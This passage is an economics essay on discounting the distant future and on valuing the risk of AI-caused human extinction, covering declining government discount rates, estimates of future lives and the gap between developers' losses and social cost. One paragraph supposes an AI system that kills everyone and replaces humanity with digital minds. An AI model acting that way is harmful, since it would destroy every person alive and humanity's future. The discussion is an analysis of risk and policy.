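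An analyst can also make the mistake less obviously by counting the danger twice. The rule raises the chance that humanity will survive the next 100 years from 37% to 61%. The analyst counts this gain of 24 percentage points but discounts it for extinction at the old rate, which leaves less than nine. Over the whole future, the rule adds about 100 years to humanity's expected survival, and the double counting reduces this to about 17.

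The remedy is to calculate the value of each future with its own hazard rate and compare the totals. Chichilnisky and colleagues allow for this by describing extinction as "perhaps partly subject to human influence". Each rate should still include dangers that the rule doesn't affect. Removing a one-time 1% chance of extinction from AI adds about one year to humanity's expected future if other hazards total 1% a year, and about ten years if they total 0.1% a year.

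In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask whether people are impatient because they will die or because humanity might go extinct. In their model, each year a person has a probability m of dying individually and humanity has a probability M of going extinct, and nobody has any other reason to prefer the present. A selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M, because he loses the same amount either way. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts at only M if the family stays the same size, because births offset ordinary deaths but not extinction. If m is 1.2% and M is 0.1%, the selfish person discounts at 1.3% and the person who cares about descendants at 0.1%. If M rises to 1%, the rates rise to 2.2% and 1%.

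In the model, the risk of extinction makes everyone more impatient, while the risk of their own death has less effect on people who care about their descendants. Neither risk explains much of the observed impatience. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments that found an average discount rate of about 33% a year, far above any plausible risk of dying.

The paradox in the paper's title is that a greater danger of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it. The paper makes an exception for measures that people believe will lower the danger. This exception is very large, because any rule or research programme meant to prevent extinction aims to lower the danger. The argument is stronger when the protection takes years to arrive. If a government pays to train safety researchers who will start work in 2040, and the hazard rate is 1% a year until then, there is a 13%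 chance that extinction comes first.

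## Declining discount rates in government appraisal

Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5% each apply to every future year. In 1998 the American economist Martin Weitzman showed that an official who can't decide between two such rates should average the weights they give to a future benefit, because averaging the rates themselves leads to large errors over long periods. Averaging the weights produces a discount rate that falls the further ahead we look.

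Suppose the right discount rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability, and will never change. The present value of $1 million in 100 years is about $370,000 at 1% and about $1,150 at 7%. The average of these two values is roughly $185,000, whereas discounting at the average rate of 4% gives less than $20,000.

Economists call the single rate that reproduces the average weight the certainty-equivalent rate. For a benefit t years away it is

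R(t) = [½(1.01)^−t + ½(1.07)^−t]^(−1/t) − 1

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, averaging the discounted values of a future benefit gives an effective annual rate of 3.5% at 10 years, 1.7% at 100 years and 1.2% at 400 years. After a century, a benefit discounted at 7% is worth almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case.

The lowest rate that anyone takes seriously has a large influence on the weight given to distant benefits. If there is even a 1-in-100 chance that the right rate is zero, a benefit keeps at least 1% of its weight however distant it is. In 2001 Weitzman went further and averaged the rates that different economists recommended, as if their disagreement were uncertainty about a fact. That is harder to justify when they disagree about ethics, because waiting won't reveal who was right.

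### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

The French economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the same reasoning seems to give the opposite answer if we average future values instead of present ones. Suppose a project costs $50,000 now and pays $1 million in 100 years, and the rate of return is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The payoff is worth $185,000 today on average, so the project looks worthwhile. But if the government invested the $50,000 instead, in 100 years it would have about $135,000 at 1% or $43 million at 7%. The average is nearly $22 million, far more than the $1 million the project pays, so the project looks like a bad investment.

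| Years ahead | Effective rate from averaging present values | Effective rate from averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 400 | 1.2% | 6.8% |

One method tends towards the lowest possible rate and the other towards the highest, although the facts are the same.

Gollier and Weitzman published a joint solution in 2010. Both calculations add up dollars as if a dollar did the same amount of good in every case. But if investments earn 7% for a century, people will be vastly richer than if investments earn 1%, so another dollar will do them much less good.

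Suppose savers have struck the right balance, so that a dollar saved today does as much good as a dollar spent. Then the $43 million in the 7% case and the $135,000 in the 1% case each do as much good as $50,000 today. The project's $1 million does as much good as $370,000 today if the rate is 1% and $1,150 if it is 7%, so the average is again $185,000. On this assumption, the project is worth doing and Weitzman's falling rate was correct.

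This assumes that a dollar today is equally valuable whichever rate turns out to be right. If it isn't, the two cases need different weights in the average, but the rate still falls towards the lowest possibility. The solution depends on people saving sensibly, which is a strong assumption over 400 years.

### Lasting uncertainty about growth

Weitzman's result also requires lasting uncertainty about the rate. If a new coin toss each year set the rate at 1% or 7%, high-rate and low-rate years would largely cancel out, and the certainty-equivalent rate would be 3.9% at every horizon.

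Economic growth provides a separate argument for a falling rate, with the same condition. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 0% or 3% a year for ever, and that an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. In 200 years people will be either as rich as we are or 369 times as rich. An extra pound will then do either as much good as it does now or almost none, so on average it will do about half as much. That corresponds to a discount rate of 0.35% a year, excluding pure time preference. If growth instead switched at random between 0% and 3% each year, the rate would be about 1.5% at every horizon.

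In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the British Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that one year's growth in British household consumption since 1948 barely predicts the next year's. A model that includes only this weak link lowers the discount rate by about 0.02 percentage points over 300 years.

The discount rate falls much further if growth could return permanently to the pattern of a past era. British consumption per person grew by about 0.4% a year between 1876 and 1925, 2.9% between 1976 and 2000, and 0.3% between 2016 and 2025. When Freeman and Groom treated historical growth patterns as possible permanent futures, three models lowered the rate by between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points over 300 years. A fourth approach isolated the pandemic collapse of 2020, and treating that as a possible permanent future too gave implausibly negative rates. Freeman and Groom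 sensibly left this approach out of their main results, but two centuries of data can't establish how long a slump might last.

### The British schedule

In 2003, Britain became the first country to adopt declining discount rates for public projects. They appeared in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging whether a project is worth its cost. The Treasury had used 10% in 1969 and 6% in the 1990s. The new schedule started at 3.5% and fell in steps to 1% after 300 years. Each rate applies only to the years in its band, so a benefit in year 40 is discounted at 3.5% for the first 30 years and 3% for the last ten.

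| Years ahead | Rate | Weight left at the end of the band | Weight left at a flat 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 36% | 36% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% | 0.62% | 0.10% |
| 201–300 | 1.5% | 0.14% | 0.0033% |
| 301 onwards | 1.0% | | |

Under the schedule, a benefit 300 years away has about 42 times the weight it would have at a flat 3.5%, but only about 0.14% of the weight of a benefit today. A benefit of £1 billion in 2326 is worth £1.4 million today, compared with £33,000 at the flat rate.

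The declining schedule has an even smaller effect on the value of the whole future. An endless series of payments of £1 million a year is worth £28.6 million at a flat 3.5% and £31.3 million under the declining schedule. Payments after year 300 account for £140,000 of the £31.3 million.

Britain derived its initial discount rate from the welfare of its own citizens but, rather oddly, took the rate of decline from a model of American interest rates between 1798 and 1999. From 2018 the Treasury told officials to apply the standard schedule only to the first 125 years, and to consider transfers between generations more broadly beyond that.

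HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force that February, included two exceptions that help later generations. For effects on life and health, officials left growth out of the rate, so it started at 1.5%. A life saved in 125 years kept 21% of its weight, compared with 2.7% for money. For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials also repeated the calculation without pure time preference. Even in that calculation, a benefit in 300 years kept only 0.35% of its weight, because the rates still allowed for growth and catastrophes.

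### The 2026 change

The Treasury said on 4 September 2026 that it would lower the discount rate to encourage investment (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The headline rate is now 3%. The University of York (2026) reported on 5 November that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and had promised to review the rate every five years.

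The university's announcement gives no rates for later years. Freeman and Groom had recommended 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. At these rates, a benefit in 100 years would count for 7.8% as much as the same benefit today, up from 5.1% under the 2003 schedule. However, if officials kept using 2.25% beyond year 125, benefits more than about 240 years away would count for less than under the 2003 schedule.

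The review advises against using any standard rate that far ahead, because small errors compound. If officials use 3% when the right rate is 2.7%, they undervalue a benefit in 100 years by 25% and one in 400 years by 69%. For effects after year 125, the review recommends "explicit welfare analysis", which means directly estimating how a project would affect people's wellbeing.

Even a modest change in the discount rate can matter politically. Britain's agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands involves payments for 99 years. When an opposition MP asked how the new rate affected the cost, a minister replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and that only their present value had changed (UK Parliament, *Chagos Islands*, 2026). If the payments were level, their present value would be about £2.9 billion under the 2003 schedule and £3.3 billion under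 the review's recommended schedule.

### France and the United States

France uses a discount rate of 3.2%, of which 1.2% is for the passage of time and 2% is for risk, according to Freeman and Groom's international comparison. The risk part is higher for projects that pay off mainly when the economy is doing well. The rate is valid only to 2070, when many children alive today will still be working.

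American regulators follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. Under the 2003 version, they should calculate costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate comes from 30 years of returns on government bonds, and the 7% rate from returns on private investment. The circular includes a declining rate only as an extra test for rules that affect later generations.

A November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 lowered the main discount rate to 2% and dropped the 7% rate, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell explained. It also introduced declining rates, from 2% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in the late 2160s. The revision described when agencies could count effects outside the United States, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*.

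President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn soon after returning to office (EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the order). The budget office restored the 2003 version in February 2025 (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). That April the office's director also restored the 1992 guidance for federal spending programmes, which uses a 7% discount rate (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The government also uses 7% to tally the costs of regulation under Trump's order, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

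A benefit of $1 billion in 2126 is worth $52 million at the lower American rate and $1.2 million at the higher one. Under the 2023 revision, it would have been worth more than $138 million. The restored 3% rate is based on bond returns from about 1973 to 2003, so it does not reflect later changes in interest rates.

### Do falling rates make governments reverse their plans?

Suppose that in 2026 a government using the 2003 British schedule has to choose between £100 million in 2106 and £130 million in 2116. The decade between those dates is distant enough to be discounted at 2.5% a year, so the later sum only has to exceed £128 million, and the government chooses it. In 2106 that decade is about to begin and the rate for it is 3.5%. The later sum would now have to exceed £141 million, so the government wishes it had chosen the earlier one.

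If the rate falls because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow, changing the plan later isn't inconsistent, because the government will be responding to new information. By 2106 it will have seen 80 more years of growth. If growth has been slow and looks likely to stay slow, the rate should still be low and the government should keep the plan. If growth has been fast, people in 2116 will be richer than expected, and it makes sense to prefer the earlier sum.

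But this reply works only if governments use the new information, and for 23 years Britain didn't. In 2003 the schedule set a rate of 3% for 2040, then 37 years away. By February 2026 the year 2040 was only 14 years away, so its rate had risen to 3.5%. Growth did not justify the rise. The Treasury still assumed that consumption per person would grow by 2% a year, the average for 1949 to 1999, although it had grown by only about 0.8% a year since 2001. Reviewing the rate every five years should make it less likely that new information goes unused.

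The objection is stronger against a rate that falls for ethical reasons. Some economists would allow people to discount their own later wellbeing but not that of later generations. Freeman and Groom give an example in which pure time preference is 0.5% for 30 years and zero after that. The government can receive either £100 in 40 years or £125 in 50 years. Today the later payment is worth slightly more, £39.58 against £38.67. Thirty years on, a new generation applies 0.5% to the next 30 years and values the earlier payment at about £78 and the later one at about £76. It therefore prefers the earlier payment, even though it has learned nothing new.

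The review keeps pure time preference at 0.5% throughout. It recommends that officials also report long-term benefits without discounting, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. The risk that a later government will reverse a decision matters less for extinction than for a forest or a pension fund. A later government can cut down the forest or spend the fund, but it can't undo an earlier government's success in getting humanity through a dangerous decade.

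### The people missing from the calculation

Suppose a British official is assessing a programme that would cut the chance of AI causing human extinction in 2040 by one percentage point. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the programme would save 80 million lives on average. At the health discount rate of 1.5%, those lives count as much as 65 million lives saved today. The official can also look up the weight for benefits in 2200, but has no figure to apply it to for the people who would be alive then only if humanity survived. If the official enters zero for them, the result is the same whether the weight is 0.14% or 100%.

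None of the British, French or American discounting rules puts a value on a person's coming into existence. When a government appraises a railway, it counts the passengers of 2126, but only because it assumes they will exist whether or not the railway is built.

From 2003 the British discount rate included one percentage point for catastrophic risk, covering events that would wipe out a project's benefits, and this made later generations count for less. Three of the four papers behind that figure used an individual's chance of dying, and the fourth used the perceived risk of humanity ending within a century. If the full 1% were the annual risk of human extinction, humanity would have about a 5% chance of surviving 300 years.

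Freeman and Groom point out that the risk of a disaster should lower the discount rate if people would survive it and raise the rate if nobody would. The review recommends taking 0.5 percentage points off the rate for disasters that people survive. It would keep the one-point addition, but treat it as an allowance for the risk that projects pay off least when the economy is weak.

It also proposes a rate of 1.5% for projects that protect society from severe shocks, such as preparation for pandemics. AI safety research that would limit the damage from a disaster probably qualifies. The rate is low because help is worth more to survivors who have become poor. That reason doesn't apply to preventing extinction, because extinction leaves no survivors. The people who benefit from preventing it live in a world where the disaster never happened, and they may be very rich.

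Standard discounting also assumes that a project is small compared with the economy. In one of the review's examples, with θ at 2, a project that makes everyone about a third richer in ten years is worth only 63% of what the usual method suggests. Preventing extinction affects whether there is an economy at all. The review lists catastrophic disruption from AI among the dangers to which we may be unable to assign probabilities, and calls discounting "toothless" in such cases. But it warns that people too often use this excuse when a probability is merely hard to estimate.

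Explicit welfare analysis would at least force officials to consider the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. To compare a future with many generations to one with none, they would need to choose a zero point for wellbeing and estimate how many people would live.

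## How many future lives are at stake

About 130 million people are born each year. If that number never changed, extinction would prevent 130 million births for every further year that humanity would have lasted, so the size of the loss depends on how long that is. With a constant probability r of extinction in each century, the average is

100 / −ln(1 − r) years

At an extinction risk of one in six per century, humanity lasts about 550 more years on average, long enough for about 71 billion births. At 1% per century, it lasts about 10,000 more years, long enough for about 1.3 trillion births. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, according to Andrew Leigh's Giblin lecture, published by the Australian Treasury. That is more than half of all the people we should expect ever to live at the higher risk, and less than a tenth at the lower.

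### From one planet to ten trillion stars

The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and even a small chance that humanity lasts that long adds a lot to the expected number of future lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gives humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving that long, with ten billion lives per century. This possibility alone contributes 100 trillion expected lives.

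Settling space would allow far more future lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Bostrom then supposes that our descendants are simulated minds running on planet-sized computers. Each star could power 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at a time.

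*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates how long humanity would last and how many people would live per century if it stayed on Earth, settled the Solar System, settled the Milky Way, or spread as far as physics allows. Averaging over these possibilities gives an expected total of about 10³⁰ lives, most of them digital.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
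| Constant risk of 1 in 6 per century | 130 million births a year on Earth | 71 billion |
| Constant risk of 1% per century | 130 million births a year on Earth | 1.3 trillion |
| Global Priorities Institute | 0.1% chance of a billion years on Earth | 100 trillion |
| Bostrom, biological people | Every star in the supercluster settled | 10²³ at a time |
| Newberry | Average over Earth, space and digital futures | 10³⁰ |
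| Bostrom, simulated people | Every star powers computers, and simulated minds count as people | 10³⁸ per century |

Bostrom's figure for simulated lives in a single century is 100 million times Newberry's total. Anyone who gives Bostrom's scenario more than a one-in-100-million chance should therefore expect more lives than Newberry does. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, so the largest figures are very poor guides to how much a government should spend.

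Bostrom cares only that the numbers are huge. He argues that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of a billion is 10 million. This comparison depends on how long humanity would otherwise last, not on the number of stars, which scales the losses from delay and extinction equally. If we expect only 550 more years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of five and a half years.

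### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad used this observation to challenge people who think extinction is both very likely and overwhelmingly important to prevent. His *High risk, low reward* (2023) begins with a model in which every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same extinction risk, r.

Suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f and can't affect any later century. Our chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If we survive, we get this century and, on average, (1 − r)/r more, which together are worth v/r. The value of the cut is

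f·r × v/r = f·v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the initial level of risk cancels out of the calculation.

If we instead compare cuts in risk of the same absolute size, each cut is worth less in a more dangerous world, because something else will probably kill everyone before long. Removing a one-off 1% chance that AI causes extinction saves 80 million people now alive, on average. It also preserves about 710 million future births if humanity faces a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, compared with 13 billion if that risk is 1%.

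Thorstad tries several ways to raise the value of preventing extinction. One is to suppose that later centuries will be better or have more people in them. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. Another is to suppose that we could make every future century safer at once. If the risk starts at 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

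This is a serious problem for the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. It is a much smaller problem for the claim that the risk is given too little weight, since even the pessimist's figure of 710 million births is nearly nine times the number of living people saved.

### A short dangerous period

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. Humanity has only recently acquired the means to destroy itself, and once it learns to control them, it may be safe for a very long time. A study cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) puts the risk of extinction from natural dangers, such as asteroids, below one in 870,000 a year.

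Suppose humanity faces a one-in-six risk of extinction this century and only the natural rate of extinction risk after that. We could then expect about 94 trillion more births, and reducing AI risk by one percentage point would preserve about 1.1 trillion of them. This is around 1,600 times as many as it would preserve if the one-in-six risk continued every century.

Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period would make preventing extinction very valuable, but points out how short the period has to be. The following table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

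| Length of the dangerous period | 1% risk per century afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of this year. The first should do a great deal to get through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

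Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon, because later technology will probably be more destructive than ours. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united, so that governments stop leaving the protection of the species to each other. Thorstad thinks the required fall in risk is far larger than greater unity could explain. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as each of them does.

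He leaves out the important argument that a sufficiently capable AI might end the dangerous period by helping to control the other risks. Surviving the arrival of AI would then be unusually valuable, because much of the later danger would go away.

The expected number of future lives can be large even if we doubt that the danger will pass. Suppose you are 90% sure that the one-in-six risk will last forever and give a 10% chance to the short dangerous period above. The expected number of future births is then about 9.5 trillion, over 130 times the figure for constant risk, and nearly all of them come from the scenario you think unlikely. Averaging over uncertain discount rates had a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to last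 a billion years. But a 10% chance of safety is still a guess and needs a reason behind it.

### Can growth make humanity safer?

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why people will give up more for safety as they get richer. Poor people will accept dangerous technology because they badly need what it produces. Once they are rich, another dollar does little for them and they have more to lose by dying.

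In their model, technology A sets the most that people could consume. Society chooses a share x, consumes that share and gives up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning dangerous products or by paying to detect pandemics. Consumption is C = A·x, and the yearly hazard rate is

δ = k · A^α · x^β

where k is a constant and β > α > 0. Better technology raises the hazard rate, and a lower x reduces it. Because β is larger than α, a society that keeps its consumption fixed and puts all further progress into safety will become safer.

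A planner then chooses x. Early on, the best choice is x = 1, since the future isn't yet worth enough to justify any sacrifice, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later the planner gives up consumption until a little more would cost as much in danger as it adds in enjoyment:

C^(1−θ) = β · δ · v

Here v is the value the planner puts on humanity's future, and θ again measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so v eventually stops rising. Consumption keeps growing, which makes the left side smaller, so the hazard rate δ has to fall too. With θ at 1.5 and v steady, every fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard rate. If θ is 1 or less, the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

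The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar theory about pollution. In their simulation, with 2% growth and a 2% discount rate, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year in 2024 and starts to fall around 2050, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. The values are illustrative, and the economists chose some partly to make the curve easy to see.

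Faster progress makes humanity safer in this model because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. But this assumes that all technology moves forward together and that policy responds. In another example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops to zero. People who worry about an AI race fear something closer to this second case.

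The danger may also come from developing new technology rather than having it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them all sooner doesn't change the total, but if running many at once is disproportionately dangerous, faster growth adds risk. In the December 2025 version of the paper, the safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in that version's abstract that the safest rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". Leigh, citing a January 2026 version, concludes that growth can raise or lower the risk depending on how it affects protection.

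Thorstad criticized Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model for blaming danger on consumption when most of it comes from technology. The newer model deals with that, but he also objected that the model's planner chooses the best level of safety, which real governments and companies may not do, and this objection still applies. If the people in charge counted only a tenth of the future's value, v, because others bear the rest of the loss, they would accept a hazard rate about six times as high at the same level of technology, using the simulation's parameter values. The economists agree that bad enough policy could overturn their result. They also say the result is no argument against regulation, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by making them willing to regulate strictly.

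### Smaller families and smaller catastrophes

The constant-risk estimates assume 130 million births a year forever, but women in most high- and middle-income countries already have too few children to replace the population. If each generation were 20% smaller than the one before, 3.9 billion people would be born in the next 30 years and only another 15.6 billion after that. The total of 19.5 billion is less than a third of the 71 billion births expected at a one-in-six risk per century, even without a catastrophe that kills everyone. Birth rates may recover, for example because people who want large families pass that preference on to their children, but projecting today's birth rate over 10,000 years still requires a strong assumption.

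Population growth also affects how extinction compares with smaller catastrophes. Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99%, because survivors could rebuild. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025) accept that future lives count fully and that there could be a vast number of them, but question whether the population would recover after a smaller catastrophe.

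Their test divides the share of all present and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe by the share of the present population that it would kill. Extinction scores 1, because both shares are 100%. A plague that kills half of humanity scores close to 0 if the population soon recovers, and 1 if the population stays half as large as it would have been.

To see why the ratio matters, suppose governments care only about people now alive and already spend sensibly on that basis. The last million dollars they spend on each danger will then save the same number of living people. It might cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion, or the chance of the plague by two in a billion, and either would save eight people on average. If the plague would halve the population permanently, either use of the money would also protect the same number of future lives, so a donor who cares about the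 future would have no reason to prefer preventing extinction.

Alexandrie and Eden work out the ratio in three standard models of how many children people have.

- In the first, social norms decide family size and income makes no difference. After half the population dies, the survivors have the same number of children each as before, so the population stays half as large and the ratio is 1.
- In the second, named after Thomas Malthus, land and other resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, raise more children and fill the gap. The population recovers, but anyone who permanently expands the supply of resources also raises it permanently, so saving lives need not be the best way to help.
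- In the third, by Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents weigh children against consumption. Survivors earn higher wages because they have more machines and buildings each. They can afford more children, but time spent on children costs them more in lost pay. In one calibration the second effect wins for catastrophes that kill more than about 13% of people, and the ratio peaks at just under 2.4 when about 35% die.

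That peak would mean that killing about a third of humanity eventually leads to over 80% fewer lives than humanity would otherwise have had, which is hard to believe. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on the peak. Their better argument needs no calibration. If a nuclear war destroys half the people and half the capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages don't change, so family sizes don't either, and the population stays half as large.

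They also estimate the cost of doing the reverse. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000, so $45,000 permanently raises the population by one part in eight billion. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion of them, roughly 1,000 times as many as a published estimate for spending on biosecurity. They don't recommend the scheme, which works only if today's family economics hold more or less for ever.

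The argument depends heavily on governments already spending sensibly. If they spend too little on preventing extinction even when they count only living people, as Leigh thinks they do, the next dollar may still do more good there. Spending also rarely targets one size of disaster. A better vaccine system, for example, helps against both mild and severe pandemics. And if our descendants eventually fill all the stars they can reach, losing half the population now will mostly delay them. Alexandrie and Eden cite Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. One percentage point of extinction risk is then as bad as a delay of 50 million years.

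Extinction remains just as great a loss, but if Alexandrie and Eden are right, smaller catastrophes also eliminate far more future lives than anyone now accounts for when deciding how much to spend on prevention. In the earlier example, extinction removed 1,000,000 units of wellbeing and the 20-year catastrophe removed only 1,000. A catastrophe that left half as many people alive for the whole 10,000 years would remove 500,000.

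### Bad lives and artificial successors

A larger future is a larger loss only if the lives in it would be good on balance. The Sentience Institute points out that the case for giving priority to extinction risk depends on this. Bostrom assumes they would be, because even present-day lives are commonly thought worthwhile and a civilization able to settle the stars could probably make life at least worth living. But whoever runs 10³⁸ simulated minds may not give them decent lives, even if they can. If there is a 60% chance that the average life is worth 10 units and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, the expected value per life is only 2.

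Counting animals could also change the answer. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh notes that sentient vertebrates may outnumber humans by between 1,000 and 100,000 to one, and cites O'Brien's argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they enjoy life. If so, a future with more animals could be worse, but humans are the only species that might one day reduce wild animals' suffering.

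AI raises a further difficulty, because Newberry counts digital people among humanity's successors. Suppose an AI system kills everyone and then fills the galaxy with digital minds. If those minds are conscious and live as well as our descendants would have, the loss on the total view is eight billion deaths and hardly anything afterwards. If they feel nothing, the value of the whole future is lost, however advanced their civilization becomes. Bostrom called such a world a "Disneyland with no children" (quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025).

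Nobody knows which is more likely. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI successors would live equally good lives, in equal numbers, should reduce the expected loss of future lives by 30%. It would be inconsistent to count simulated humans among the lives that extinction prevents while ignoring conscious AIs that might exist because of it. Leaving out all digital minds avoids the inconsistency but also removes most of Newberry's 10³⁰ lives.

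## The gap between developers' losses and the social cost

The last premise of the underpricing argument is that the gap between private loss and social cost is large. The private loss is mostly money and the social cost is mostly lives, so comparing them requires a price for a life. One such price is the $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL) that American regulators use.

### What the $10 million measures

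Suppose 10,000 people work at a factory where each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident this year, and each would give up $1,000 in pay to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies get their figures mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Researchers can also look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or ask them what they would pay to reduce a risk. For 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a VSL of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

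The value of a statistical life describes how people trade money against small risks. It isn't the sum for which someone would agree to die, and hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Even a 1% risk is large by this standard. At $10 million a life, removing it is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American output per person, about $85,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and that people can spread the cost over the years before the danger arrives. If it arrives within two decades, the cost is around 5% of income a year.

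### From shareholders to everyone alive

At the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. A 1% chance of human extinction therefore gives its shareholders an expected loss of about $17.5 billion.

The people who run the company would also die. Suppose 1,000 of them have a real say in its decisions and each values their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the official figure. A 1% risk then costs them another $10 billion, which brings the private loss to $27.5 billion.

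If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss for the 340 million people in the United States is $34 trillion. For all 8.2 billion people alive, it is $820 trillion, about 30,000 times the private loss and several times the world's annual output.

The $10 million VSL is an American figure, and average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average at market exchange rates. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* cites studies in which VSL rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. If it rises by 1%, the average VSL worldwide is about $1.67 million and the expected loss falls to $137 trillion. If it rises by 0.5%, a person on the average income has a VSL of about $4.1 million, and the expected loss is at most $335 trillion.

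A farmer in Malawi has a low VSL only because he has little money. Income-based values are right for predicting what people would pay for safety, but valuing all lives equally is closer to what most of us mean when we ask how bad the deaths would be. The choice also affects the share of the loss borne by the country that regulates the company. Americans bear about 4% of the loss if all lives count equally and about a quarter if their value depends on income.

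### Adding later generations

If 130 million people are born every year for ever, and a government discounts their lives at a yearly rate of r (pure time preference plus the hazard rate), all later births together count as much as

130 million / r

lives today. At 3% that is about 4.3 billion lives, at 1% it is 13 billion, and at 0.1% it is 130 billion. Adding them to the 8.2 billion people alive multiplies the loss by about 1.5, 2.6 and 17.

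| Who counts | Expected loss from a 1% risk, at $10 million a life | With a world average of $1.67 million |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Shareholders and 1,000 decision-makers | $27.5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| Everyone in the United States | $34 trillion | $34 trillion |
| Everyone alive | $820 trillion | $137 trillion |
| Everyone alive and later births at 3% | $1,250 trillion | $210 trillion |
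| Everyone alive and later births at 1% | $2,120 trillion | $350 trillion |
| Everyone alive and later births at 0.1% | $13,800 trillion | $2,300 trillion |

In the last three rows, a life that never begins counts as great a loss as a death, which is the first premise in its strongest form. The estimates also assume that the birth rate stays constant and that future lives are good. Counting each newborn the same as a living person probably understates the loss, because living people have, on average, already lived part of their lives.

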